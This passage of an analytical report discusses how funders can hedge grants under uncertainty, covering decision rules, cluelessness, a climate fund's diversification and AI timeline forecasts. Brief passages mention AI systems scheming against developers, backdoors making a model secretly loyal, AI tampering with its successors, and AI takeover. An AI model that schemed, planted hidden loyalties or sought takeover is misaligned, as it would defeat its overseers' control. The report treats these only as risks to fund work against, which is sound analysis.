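Minimax regret compares each option with the one that would have turned out best. If A is right, two A grants achieve 6, so the funder's regret is 5 after splitting, 6 after making no grants and 10 after making two B grants. If B is right, the regrets are the same with A and B swapped. Splitting has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule selects it too.

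Both rules are usually criticized for letting the worst case govern the choice however unlikely it is. If the funder later became 99% sure of A, two A grants would be worth 5.9 units on average, but a funder using maximin would still choose the split, which is worth 1. Minimax regret has the further problem that adding a very unlikely answer can change the choice. Suppose someone thinks of a third answer, C, under which each B grant would do 50 units of good and A grants would do nothing. The maximum regret from splitting then rises to 50, while the maximum from two B grants stays at 10. A funder using minimax regret would now choose two B grants, even if C had one chance in a million of being true. The funder could leave out the least likely answers, but choosing the cut-off takes some judgement of probability, which the funder lacked to begin with.

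A milder version of maximin chooses the option whose lowest average payoff, across the plausible range of probabilities, is highest. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, it still chooses the split. With a range of 0.6 to 0.9, two A grants are worth at least 2 on average, so it chooses them. In this example, the milder rule favours the hedge only if the funder's range includes probabilities on both sides of one half. That limit seems sensible, because a funder who is sure that A is more likely, but unsure how much more likely, has little reason to fund B.

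### Whether anyone can list the harms

These calculations assume that *g* and *h* are known. If the harm from a wrong grant could be from 1 to 4 units, the net effect of the split is between −1 and 2 units, and the funder again cannot tell whether the split does good.

In some causes people can at least attempt the estimate. A commenter on St Jules's post wanted to offset the farmed-animal suffering that might follow from saving a human life. If the person lives sixty more years, and ten farmed animals are alive at any time to feed them, that comes to 600 animal-years. The commenter used an estimate that a dollar given to corporate campaigns moves hens from battery cages to aviaries for a total of ten hen-years, and guessed that this is a tenth as good as sparing the animals farm life altogether. On those figures, offsetting the harm would take $600, about a fifth of the cost of saving the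 life. The inputs are rough, but it is clear what someone would have to measure to improve them.

Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, doubts that anyone can be this clear about AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025), host Rob Wiblin suggests that some safety work is now about 60% likely to help, if it matters at all, judged over the next few decades. Karnofsky broadly agrees for goals on that scale. For effects on the whole long-run future, which motivate many people in the field, he thinks the odds are "worse than 51/49". *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) paraphrases this as a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. The paraphrase leaves out the possibility that any given piece of work makes no difference, which Wiblin considers by far the most likely.

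Karnofsky's example is research to detect whether an AI system is scheming against its developers. Such research might draw people to a method that fails and away from one that would have worked. It might make them think the problem is closer to solved than it is, or help a small group control powerful AI well enough to seize power. These harms do not all depend on one crux, so no single partner grant could offset them all, and each additional partner could have side effects. Experience may not reveal the harms. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* describes "hidden failure", in which a project has users, citations and funding, but the people running it do not realise that it achieves nothing or makes things worse.

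One of the tensions Karnofsky and Wiblin discuss looks like something a funder could hedge. Restricting advanced AI to a few tightly regulated actors may reduce the risk that AI systems take over, while spreading it widely may reduce the risk that a small group of people takes over. Wiblin suggests developing policies for both approaches, so that governments can use whichever addresses the larger threat. Karnofsky replies that giving a government an option is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power or what they will do with it. A funder who pays for both sets of policies does not control which one a government adopts, and it may adopt the wrong one.

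The two sides of a hedge can also cause the same harm. Pause advocacy and company engagement both draw attention to how powerful AI may become. Suppose that attention prompted more investment in AI than caution about it, and reduced the value of each grant by one unit. The pair with *g* = 3 and *h* = 2 would then achieve −1 under both answers instead of 1. The hedge protects the funder against being wrong about the crux it covers, but someone has to identify the shared harm before the funder can look for a grant to offset it.

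Some researchers think the list of possible harms can never be complete enough. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that people have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, that is, no reason based on the consequences for everyone, everywhere, for all time. To justify such a preference, DiGiovanni says, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would find one action better. He thinks nobody has such grounds, because everyone's picture of the consequences is too coarse. Some outcomes have occurred to no one, and people can imagine others only vaguely, a problem he calls unawareness. St Jules's ranges allow for uncertainty about how good or bad the known effects are, but a donor cannot check a portfolio against effects missing from the list.

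A common reply is that unknown effects could be good or bad, so they should cancel out on average. DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect an exact balance, because discovering a new consequence should change what people believe about those still undiscovered. A commenter called this good news, since people who know which way their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni responded that the evidence points in several directions and does not settle how to weigh them.

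Other critics point out that people also face unknown consequences in everyday decisions, where they presumably are not clueless. DiGiovanni thinks the difference is that everyday mechanisms are much better understood. *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends giving preference to simple, robust arguments as a practical alternative. A contest for essays against cluelessness drew 76 entries in August 2026, and Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay on "third actions and mixed actions". But Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that no entry significantly changed the judges' minds, and the judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. Two of the three judges, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, had already publicly defended cluelessness, so the verdict adds little independent support for that position.

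Clifton had acted on the argument by stepping down as leader of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent futures containing vast amounts of suffering. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (Clifton, Cook and Taylor, 2025) explains that he had come to believe that nobody can tell whether such work reduces expected suffering or increases it. Cook and Taylor, who took over from him, accept that long-term effects are hard to predict but think the work should continue.

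In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop a way to keep making choices by setting aside the consequences about which one is clueless and deciding based on the rest. The main objection they consider is that this can produce circular rankings of options. They conclude that the method favours helping people and animals in the near term. A commenter on a forum post about the idea, also titled *Bracketing cluelessness*, expects that AI risk work would struggle to match the best animal welfare projects on cost-effectiveness under this method.

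If DiGiovanni is right, a hedge cannot resolve sign uncertainty about the whole long-run future. But his argument counts equally against committing all the money to one side. A funder with a narrower aim, such as making an AI catastrophe less likely in the next thirty years, has fewer harms to consider and can at least try to estimate *g* and *h*.

### Work that helps under either answer, and waiting

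A funder who cannot estimate the harms well might avoid one-sided grants. Suppose a third kind of grant does *r* units of good whether A or B is right. Two such grants achieve 2*r*, while the hedge achieves *g* − *h*. With *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, the two grants do more good than the hedge if *r* is above 0.5, a sixth of what a one-sided grant achieves when it is right. If wrong grants did no harm, *r* would have to exceed 1.5, or half of what a right one achieves. Work that helps under either answer is therefore most attractive where one-sided grants do serious harm when they are wrong.

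Karnofsky's discussion of security suggests protecting AI models from sabotage as a candidate. Sabotage includes planting hidden instructions that make a model secretly loyal to someone. If ten companies have similar models, protecting three from sabotage leaves the world with three reliable models, whereas protecting three from theft achieves little because a thief can steal from the other seven. Protection from sabotage also helps whether the saboteur is a person or an AI system tampering with its successors, so its value does not depend on which of them is the greater threat.

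However, the same work depends heavily on a different crux, which is whether the companies will adopt it. If they don't, it achieves nothing. It might even do harm. Wiblin mentions an argument from the Center for AI Safety that China and the United States might avoid a military AI race if each feared that the other had sabotaged its models. Better protection would weaken that deterrent. Karnofsky thinks it is also quite possible that both countries would take the risk and race anyway. A funder who calls a project robust should therefore specify which cruxes it is robust to, and estimate *r* under each answer.

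Waiting also avoids the harm from a wrong grant, at least for the moment. A funder who keeps the money until the answer is known can put both grants on the right side and achieve 6 units. Let *q* be the chance that the answer arrives while the money can still pay for useful work, and suppose the money otherwise achieves nothing. Waiting is then worth 6*q* on average, which beats the hedge if *q* is above one sixth and beats two robust grants if *q* is above *r*/3. The hedge looks weak here because *h* is close to *g*, so it achieves little. If wrong grants did no harm, *q* would have to be above one half for waiting to beat the hedge. It would have to be higher still if the organisations the funder wanted to back later might close in the meantime.

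A funder who waits keeps control of the choice, unlike a government that inherits a policy option. DiGiovanni mentions saving resources as an option for people who accept much of his argument but still think some cautious actions are justified. Saving can also do harm, for instance if other donors follow the example and urgent work goes unfunded.

St Jules suggests a compromise in which a donor acts now and offsets the side effects later, or relies on others to do so. This could work for a grant whose worst effect is a badly drafted law, because a legislature can amend it. It would fail if a grant sped up the building of a dangerous system and the damage happened before anyone could pay to prevent it.

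## A precedent: climate grants chosen to work when other strategies fail

Climate funders, like AI funders, have to commit money before they know which strategies will work. The Founders Pledge Climate Fund has deliberately hedged against this uncertainty since 2021. Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give to charity, but anyone can donate to the fund. The fund's manager, Johannes Ackva, and his colleagues look for strategies that would still help if the most popular ones failed, a method they call "robust diversification".

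### Why a tonne of carbon matters more in a hotter world

*A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, 2021) bases its method on the premise that each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last. Economists call this relationship convex. In the median economic model the guide cites, damage grows about fivefold between 1.5 and 3 degrees of warming, and about eightfold between 3 and 6. Ackva and his co-authors think such models understate the damage, but they trust the shape of the curve because all the models share it. Cutting warming from 5 degrees to 4.5 therefore prevents more harm than cutting it from 3 to 2.5.

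Very hot worlds are also worlds where the popular strategies have probably failed, since it is hard to reach 6 degrees if wind and solar power succeed. The guide has an example with invented probabilities:

| | 3 degrees of warming | 6 degrees of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream technologies succeed | 40% | 10% |
| Mainstream technologies fail | 10% | 40% |

Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does 1 unit of damage in the 3-degree world and 12 in the 6-degree world, figures that Ackva and colleagues use in a separate illustration. A grant that prevents one tonne only if the mainstream technologies succeed is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.6 units on average. A grant that prevents one tonne only if they fail is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 4.9 units. The second grant is worth about three times as much, even though success and failure are equally likely. If warming did not depend on the technologies,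 each combination would have a 25% chance and both grants would be worth 3.25 units.

Taken alone, this is an argument for funding only grants that work when other strategies fail, not for splitting the money. A funder who controlled every climate dollar would spend them all on such grants if returns were constant, and about 90% of them under the square-root returns used earlier. In practice, other donors already pay for the mainstream strategies. In the Packard Foundation's *In Conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, Mountford puts foundations' giving for climate mitigation at $6 billion in 2024. The Climate Fund granted less than 1% of that sum in 2025, so it can specialise in neglected strategies while the field as a whole still funds both kinds.

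How far to favour the worst scenarios depends on how likely they are. In 2021, Ackva and colleagues gave a 3% chance to the most pessimistic of the standard emissions scenarios, with about 5 degrees of warming, and a 9.5% chance to the most optimistic. They estimated that an extra tonne of emissions does 28 times as much damage in the pessimistic scenario, so that scenario counted about nine times as much in their planning. That comparison leaves out the scenarios in between. In a July 2024 talk, *How philanthropy can drive systematic climate risk reduction*, Ackva concluded from newer forecasts that preventing emissions is worth most in worlds with 2 to 3 degrees of warming. Hotter worlds are worse, but so unlikely that they matter less overall. Damage that accelerates with warming is therefore a reason to prepare for bad outcomes, but not necessarily for the very worst.

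### Which grants gain under which outcome

Robust diversification means combining strategies whose uncertainties are negatively correlated, so that if one turns out badly, another will probably turn out well. This is close to what this report means by opposite exposure. Robust diversification also means preferring strategies that still work in the worst worlds, where countries cooperate little and voters will not pay much to cut emissions.

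The guide's best example of negative correlation concerns carbon lock-in, which happens when long-lived assets such as coal plants commit a country to decades of emissions. One strategy is to campaign for governments to develop new clean technologies. Another is to help fast-growing countries avoid building coal plants. If owners can cheaply retrofit or retire existing plants, new technologies will do a lot of good, and what countries build today matters less. If they can't, the new technologies may arrive too late to replace much, and preventing construction matters more. The two strategies therefore do better under opposite answers to the same question, and pursuing one doesn't interfere with the other.

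Ackva also pairs faster decarbonisation with carbon removal, taking carbon dioxide out of the air. The fund backed the Clean Air Task Force and TerraPraxis, which promote low-carbon energy technologies, and Carbon180, which promotes removal. Removal will be especially valuable if cutting emissions proves hard. Ackva and colleagues say that their principle applies here only "to a lesser degree", and the caution seems right because someone has to pay for removal. Governments may well pay if emissions stay high because the technology disappoints, but if emissions stay high because governments have lost interest, removal will probably go unfunded too.

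By 2024, Ackva was organising the portfolio around three uncertainties: who would win the US election, how far wind and solar could replace fossil fuels, and how much energy poorer countries would need as they grew. The table combines these with the two pairs from 2021.

| Uncertainty | Work that gains if the answer is favourable | Work that gains if it is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Will US politics favour climate policy? | Mainstream environmental groups, which other donors fund | DEPLOY/US, which builds up right-of-centre groups that support clean energy |
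| Can wind and solar do nearly the whole job? | Wind and solar programmes, which other donors fund | Groups promoting advanced nuclear and geothermal power, which run day and night |
| Will poorer countries grow without much extra energy? | Little extra work needed | Energy for Growth Hub, which works to remove obstacles to building clean power |
| Can owners easily replace or retrofit existing plants? | Campaigns for new technologies | Clean Air Task Force's expansion into countries that are still building their energy systems |
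| Will emissions fall quickly? | Clean Air Task Force and TerraPraxis | Carbon180 |

Some of these grants keep their value when the answer is favourable. Ackva expected right-of-centre groups to be useful whoever won the White House, because small majorities in Congress would make a few Republicans decisive. He thought these groups would be even more useful after a Republican win. They were also short of money, receiving about $30 million a year in total, compared with over $300 million for groups on the left.

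The fund started with small grants, giving $850,000 to the Clean Air Task Force and $400,000 to Carbon180 after Joe Biden's victory in 2020. In 2024 it granted $12.5 million, of which $8.7 million went to DEPLOY/US, according to Founders Pledge's *$50M Anonymous Donation Powers Climate Solutions in a Pivotal Moment* (2025). The fund's impact report for 2025, Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* (2025), puts that year's grants at $38.8 million, which Ackva rounds to $40 million. Nearly three fifths of that went to DEPLOY/US in a single grant of $22.8 million. A further gift of $60 million in 2026 brought the total the fund has received to over $178 million, according to Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years*.

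### What happened when the political risk arrived

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That July, Congress repealed most of the tax credits for wind, solar and electric vehicles, and over the year the administration cut staff at the Department of Energy and cancelled billions of dollars in grants. In the impact report, Ackva writes that the risks he and his colleagues had warned about since 2021 "have now largely materialized", and that the fund was unusually well prepared.

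Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a more modest account in *Robust to Risk*, published that November. They admit that they concentrated on technological risks at first and only began to invest heavily against political ones in 2023. They also say they did not expect the assault on government capacity. The 2021 guide did give extra probability to futures in which attention to climate change fades, but the most worrying cause it identified was rivalry or war between great powers. The guide was right that political support could collapse but mostly wrong about how.

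The fund's early grants to DEPLOY/US were a hedge, because they began in November 2023, when Ackva put the Democrats' chance of keeping the presidency at about 60%. The $22.8 million followed in 2025, after the election, so it could protect only against the results of later ones. The early grants may have made the large one possible, because by 2025 DEPLOY/US had a network of over 30 organisations ready to use the money. In this way they were much like the first-year grants in the earlier two-year example.

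The fund's most advertised result concerns the Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office, which lends money to bring new energy technologies to market. When the office came under threat, a $1 million grant paid for DEPLOY/US to coordinate eight right-of-centre groups in its defence. Congress kept the office and gave it $1 billion for a new financing programme. Founders Pledge credits the groups with this outcome.

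The groups may well have helped, but the evidence is thin. *Robust to Risk* supports the claim with an article by Danielle Franz of the American Conservation Coalition, which belongs to the DEPLOY/US network. Franz reports that the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, had praised the office as lean and efficient, so it had a powerful supporter within the administration. An outside evaluator could ask congressional staff what changed their minds, or look at why the same department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations fared so much worse, with both the president and the House proposing no new money for it. Even then, it would be hard to separate the campaign's effect from the administration's own preferences.

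*Robust to Risk*, by Ackva and colleagues, distinguishes reducing a risk, by fighting the cuts directly, from hedging it, by funding work that the cuts cannot reach. By that definition, defending the office was also not a hedge. Their main hedge against American politics is to fund work in other regions, yet the US grants described in the impact report add up to about $30 million, roughly three quarters of the year's total. They defend staying in a risky place by comparing it to a bet that used to pay $10 on a coin toss and now pays $10 only if a die shows one or two. The bet's average payoff has fallen from $5 to $3.33, but it still beats a certain $1. This reasoning is sound for a risk-neutral funder, but the fund remained heavily exposed to the risk that had just materialised.

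It is also unclear how well other regions offset American losses. Europe may attract companies and researchers leaving the United States, which would make grants there more valuable. But the same report describes a worldwide decline in political support for climate policy and warns that splitting money between the United States and Europe does little if both face the same obstacles. Its authors still believe that the specific risks in each region are largely separate. Politics worsened in both places in the same year, but a single year does little to test that belief.

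Advanced nuclear and geothermal power did better. The fund had backed them for years in case wind and solar reached technical limits, but they gained ground mainly because the administration liked them and data centres increased demand for electricity. Congress kept their tax credits while cutting those for wind and solar. The grants therefore looked good for a different reason from the one the fund had for making them. This supports having a varied portfolio, but it is little evidence of the fund's ability to pick the right crux.

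Bad times can also stop the grants meant for them from working. Ackva and colleagues estimate that budget cuts lower the value of typical US innovation grants by 32%, and that lost staff and cancelled awards each lower it by another 30%. If these risks are independent, a grant exposed to all of them keeps only a third of its value. In the earlier calculation, a loss that large would reduce the value of the grant for failure from 4.9 units to 1.6, the same as the grant for success.

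No independent evaluation settles how much the hedge achieved. Founders Pledge chose which results to publish and judged its own part in them. The impact report lists laws, publications and new organisations, but does not estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the 2025 grants prevented or what the same money would have done elsewhere. Large repeat gifts show that a donor trusts the fund, but they don't measure what its grants achieved. Even a perfect account of 2025 would cover only one outcome of an election that the fund had considered close to even. If the Democrats had won, the grants to DEPLOY/US would have looked less useful, but the decision to make them would have been no worse.

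### What AI funders have in common with the climate fund

Climate funders share a measurable goal. The 2021 guide acknowledges that an advocacy grant might prevent a tonne of carbon dioxide for anything from a tenth of a cent to $10, a range of 10,000 to one. But climate funders can at least state that range and compare strategies using published forecasts of emissions and warming. AI funders may agree that they want to make a catastrophe less likely, but they have no comparable unit for measuring progress. If two of them disagree about whether a grant lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point or raised it, they can't settle the question by measurement.

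The fund's grantees also seldom obstruct each other. It has backed three ways of dealing with existing coal plants: capturing their carbon, replacing their boilers with nuclear heat, and replacing them with geothermal heat. These compete for the same plants, but Ackva and colleagues consider this a minor drawback because one success would be worth a few failures. The fund's allies conflict more seriously with the mainstream groups that others support. For example, large environmental organisations opposed reforms to speed up permits for energy projects, while the fund paid for work to promote them. AI funders can also find pairs with little conflict, such as work for short timelines and work for long ones, but pause advocacy and company engagement may interfere with each other much more.

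AI funding does share the climate fund's main reason for preparing for failure. Additional grants will matter less if AI companies handle safety well without outside pressure than if they don't. The 2021 guide makes the same comparison, arguing that a chance that advanced AI will turn out to be safe is no reason to stop preparing for the possibility that it won't. The main difference is that AI funders have no set date for learning whether companies can be steered from within. Ackva knew that voters would settle his largest political uncertainty in November 2024, and that there would still be decades of emissions to influence afterwards.

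## Funding work for short and for long timelines

Most work for short timelines and most work for long ones hardly interfere with each other, like the safeguards and doctoral training in the earlier example, so timelines are one of the easier AI cruxes to hedge. Forecasts of when AI will transform the world differ by decades, and funders have to decide now how much to give each side, though the answer may come too late to help them.

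### How far apart the forecasts are

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

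Their main evidence is a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Lifland and colleagues describe their analysis of why their earlier model went wrong as highly preliminary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

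The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) in April and May 2026, before METR's report. The survey defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

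Since 2020, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have predicted when someone will announce the first general AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* reproduces the question's requirements, one of which is that a single system reliably pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it. In a July 2026 copy of Metaculus's question list, the median forecast is November 2030, with a 25% chance of an announcement before late March 2028 and a 25% chance of one after October 2036. In October 2025, the median was June 2033.

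These definitions explain only part of the gap. A company could hand its research to AI long before any system can do a tax lawyer's job at an acceptable price. But the two groups also disagree about how quickly AI will advance. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The institute's median expert gives about a 20% chance that AI will beat a 90th-percentile professional, within a cost limit, by 2039, even though this requires less ability.

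Neither group's record settles the matter. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that no group's forecasts seem especially reliable, although every group has moved its dates earlier.

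The forecasts also change faster than most grants can. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. By November, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had dropped from about 2030 to 2027. A foundation that rebuilt its programme around each update would have discarded its plans twice before a new doctoral student had finished the first year.

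### Which work needs years

The examples below come from *Broad Timelines* (2026) by the philosopher Toby Ord, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, and *What timelines to act on* by Oscar Delaney. The first two are from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

| Work | Timelines on which it does most | Reason |
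|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques | Short | Companies could use them at once, but newer techniques may replace them |
| Policy work inside AI companies | Very short | The companies leading today will probably build the crucial systems |
| US government policy | Almost any | Washington is likely to matter whenever AI arrives |
| AI safety research and institutions in China | Long | They take years to build, and China is likelier to lead later |
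| Support for candidates for state or junior national office | Long | Winners need time to reach more powerful posts |
| Outreach to school and college students | Long | The students need years of training and experience |
| New research fields, foundational research, doctorates and books | Long | Most of the benefit comes after several years |

Some short-timeline work keeps part of its value if AI develops slowly. Taylor and MacAskill point out that a team working on urgent problems also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems later. A doctorate completed in 2031 does not keep its value in the same way if the crucial decisions were made in 2028.

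### Hedging towards an early date, or betting on it

Ord thinks people should spread their probability broadly over possible dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines, because well-informed forecasters still disagree and many individually give wide ranges. He is forecasting the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

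Ord uses "hedging" to mean leaning somewhat further towards an early date than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for early arrival. A foundation that thought early arrival was 20% likely would be hedging if it spent 35% of its money on that possibility, and betting if it spent 95%. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge much more. He thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly, and he worries that they may have started to bet. He isn't sure, because nobody knows the field's full portfolio, and his impression comes partly from seeing many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones.

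Ord's best argument for slower work is a calculation about writing a book. A book takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, publish and promote. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have if it were certain to come out in time. It is still the better choice if, when it does come out in time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative.

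That 80% depends on Ord's forecast. His essay also gives Kokotajlo's distribution from before the November update, which is much less favourable to slow projects. The table applies the same calculation to several forecasts, though the forecasts cover different events.

| Forecast | Date by which the work must pay off | Chance that it is in time |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% |
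| Kokotajlo, before November 2026 | January 2033 | 37% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 copy | October 2036 | 25% |
| Ord | 2031 | About 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2039 | About 80% |

Under Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, a project that pays off in January 2033 must do 2.7 times as much good as a quick one to be worth choosing. That bar is high but plausible, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, according to Ord. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

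The 80% figure is too high for work whose benefits arrive gradually. On Ord's distribution, the chance that AI has not arrived falls from 80% after five years to 50% after twelve. If it falls steadily, a training programme whose benefits are spread evenly over those seven years keeps about 65% of its value. Ord also acknowledges that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which gives immediate work an advantage that is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late.

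In Ord's experience, people overestimate the urgency. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI was too close, and readers now tell him it led them into the field. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and over 10,000 people have since joined. AI governance was hardly a field when Allan Dafoe described it to him ten years ago, and now hundreds of people work in it. Ord chose these examples because they succeeded, so they show that slow projects can pay off greatly, but not how often.

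### How much a success is worth at each date

A funder who knew how likely AI was to arrive on each possible date would still need to know how much good their money could do in each case. Taylor and MacAskill call this leverage, and Delaney writes that it has received far less attention than the probabilities. Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development, leaving aside how likely each date is.

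| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A current US front-runner | Probably a US company or government project, with a substantial chance of China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Society's experience with AI | Little use outside software | Nearly a decade of using today's systems or better | Deep integration into the economy |
| Speed of progress after automation | Very rapid | Probably slower | Probably slowest |
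| Position of people working on AI safety | Fairly rich, but unable to spend most of the money well in time | More time to expand and spend | Twenty more years of learning and growth, but perhaps few great opportunities left |

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways of doing good. Takeover impact comes from reducing the risk that AI seizes control from people, and it equals the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Trajectory impact comes from making a future without takeover better, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. A funder who reduces takeover risk therefore achieves much less if a dictator would rule instead.

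Each author estimated how good the future would be without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in the best possible futures, which would require all four things to go well.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
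| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Resulting multiplier | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's multipliers are far lower than Taylor's, but both authors rate 2035 highest. They expect progress in 2027 to be so rapid that a few people could seize control, and they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by 2045.

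Funders can use the multipliers to choose between dates. If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 29% more than work aimed at 2035 to do the same good on Taylor's figures (0.27/0.21 ≈ 1.29), or by 54% more on MacAskill's (0.068/0.044 ≈ 1.54). Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 should prefer 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 points then on Taylor's figures, or about 1.5 on MacAskill's. By the same method, work aimed at 2045 has to reduce the risk by 93% more than work aimed at 2035 on Taylor's figures, or by 58% more on MacAskill's.

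Probabilities can outweigh these multipliers. Suppose a funder could cut the risk twice as much in 2027 as in 2035. If both dates are equally likely, the funder should choose 2027 on either author's figures. If 2035 is three times as likely, weighting by probability reduces the twofold advantage to a ratio of two thirds, well below 1.29, and the funder should choose 2035. The forecasts differ on the chance of 2027 by much more than a factor of three, so which forecast a funder believes will usually matter more than the choice between Taylor's and MacAskill's multipliers.

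The advice also differs for workers and funders. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could reduce risk enough in 2027 to meet the condition. If AI arrives that soon, such people will be the main shortage, and money cannot train many more of them in time. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. With more time, funders can build organisations and train staff, and they may be able to hire large numbers of AI workers while people can still control them. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders trying to prevent a takeover concentrate on dates closer to 2035. For trajectory impact they tentatively favour 2045, because they expect takeover to be less likely on longer timelines and cannot tell whether improving the future will be easier or harder. But they note that people working on AI safety have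 close links to the leading companies now and would probably have less influence over a government project or one in China.

A foundation that follows this advice can still fund work for 2027. Its grant could let an experienced researcher leave a less useful job this month, and that kind of help is scarce if timelines are short. The advice is against trying to spend the whole endowment this way.

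Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in their numbers. They call the work a rough research note and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Before doing the calculation, they had expected later dates to look better. They changed their minds largely because they had underestimated how much more likely China's dominance becomes with time. They consider the distinction between risk reduction and the value of the future more important than any of the figures.

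The table supports their caution. If 2027 and 2035 differed only in the first two rows, 2035 would lead by about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Almost all the rest of its lead comes from the rows on values and reflection. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last one. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the stated 0.14. Correcting this error lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. Their agreement that 2035 comes first is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because they worked on the question together and one of MacAskill's considerations came from Taylor.

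### Which futures a funder can still change

Delaney lists considerations on each side without assigning numbers. Four favour acting on shorter timelines. If timelines are short, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work matters more. The near future is easier to predict, so plans are more likely to fit it. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in cases where it comes unusually early. And it is easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse.

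Other considerations favor funding work for long timelines. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence later. Some work, such as movement building and perhaps some international agreements, requires many steps that must happen in order. A future US administration may be more open to safety rules than the present one. If catastrophe is very likely, most of the futures that people can still save may be ones in which AI develops slowly. The very best futures may require long preparation, although Delaney, like Taylor and MacAskill, notes that autocracies may be stronger by then.

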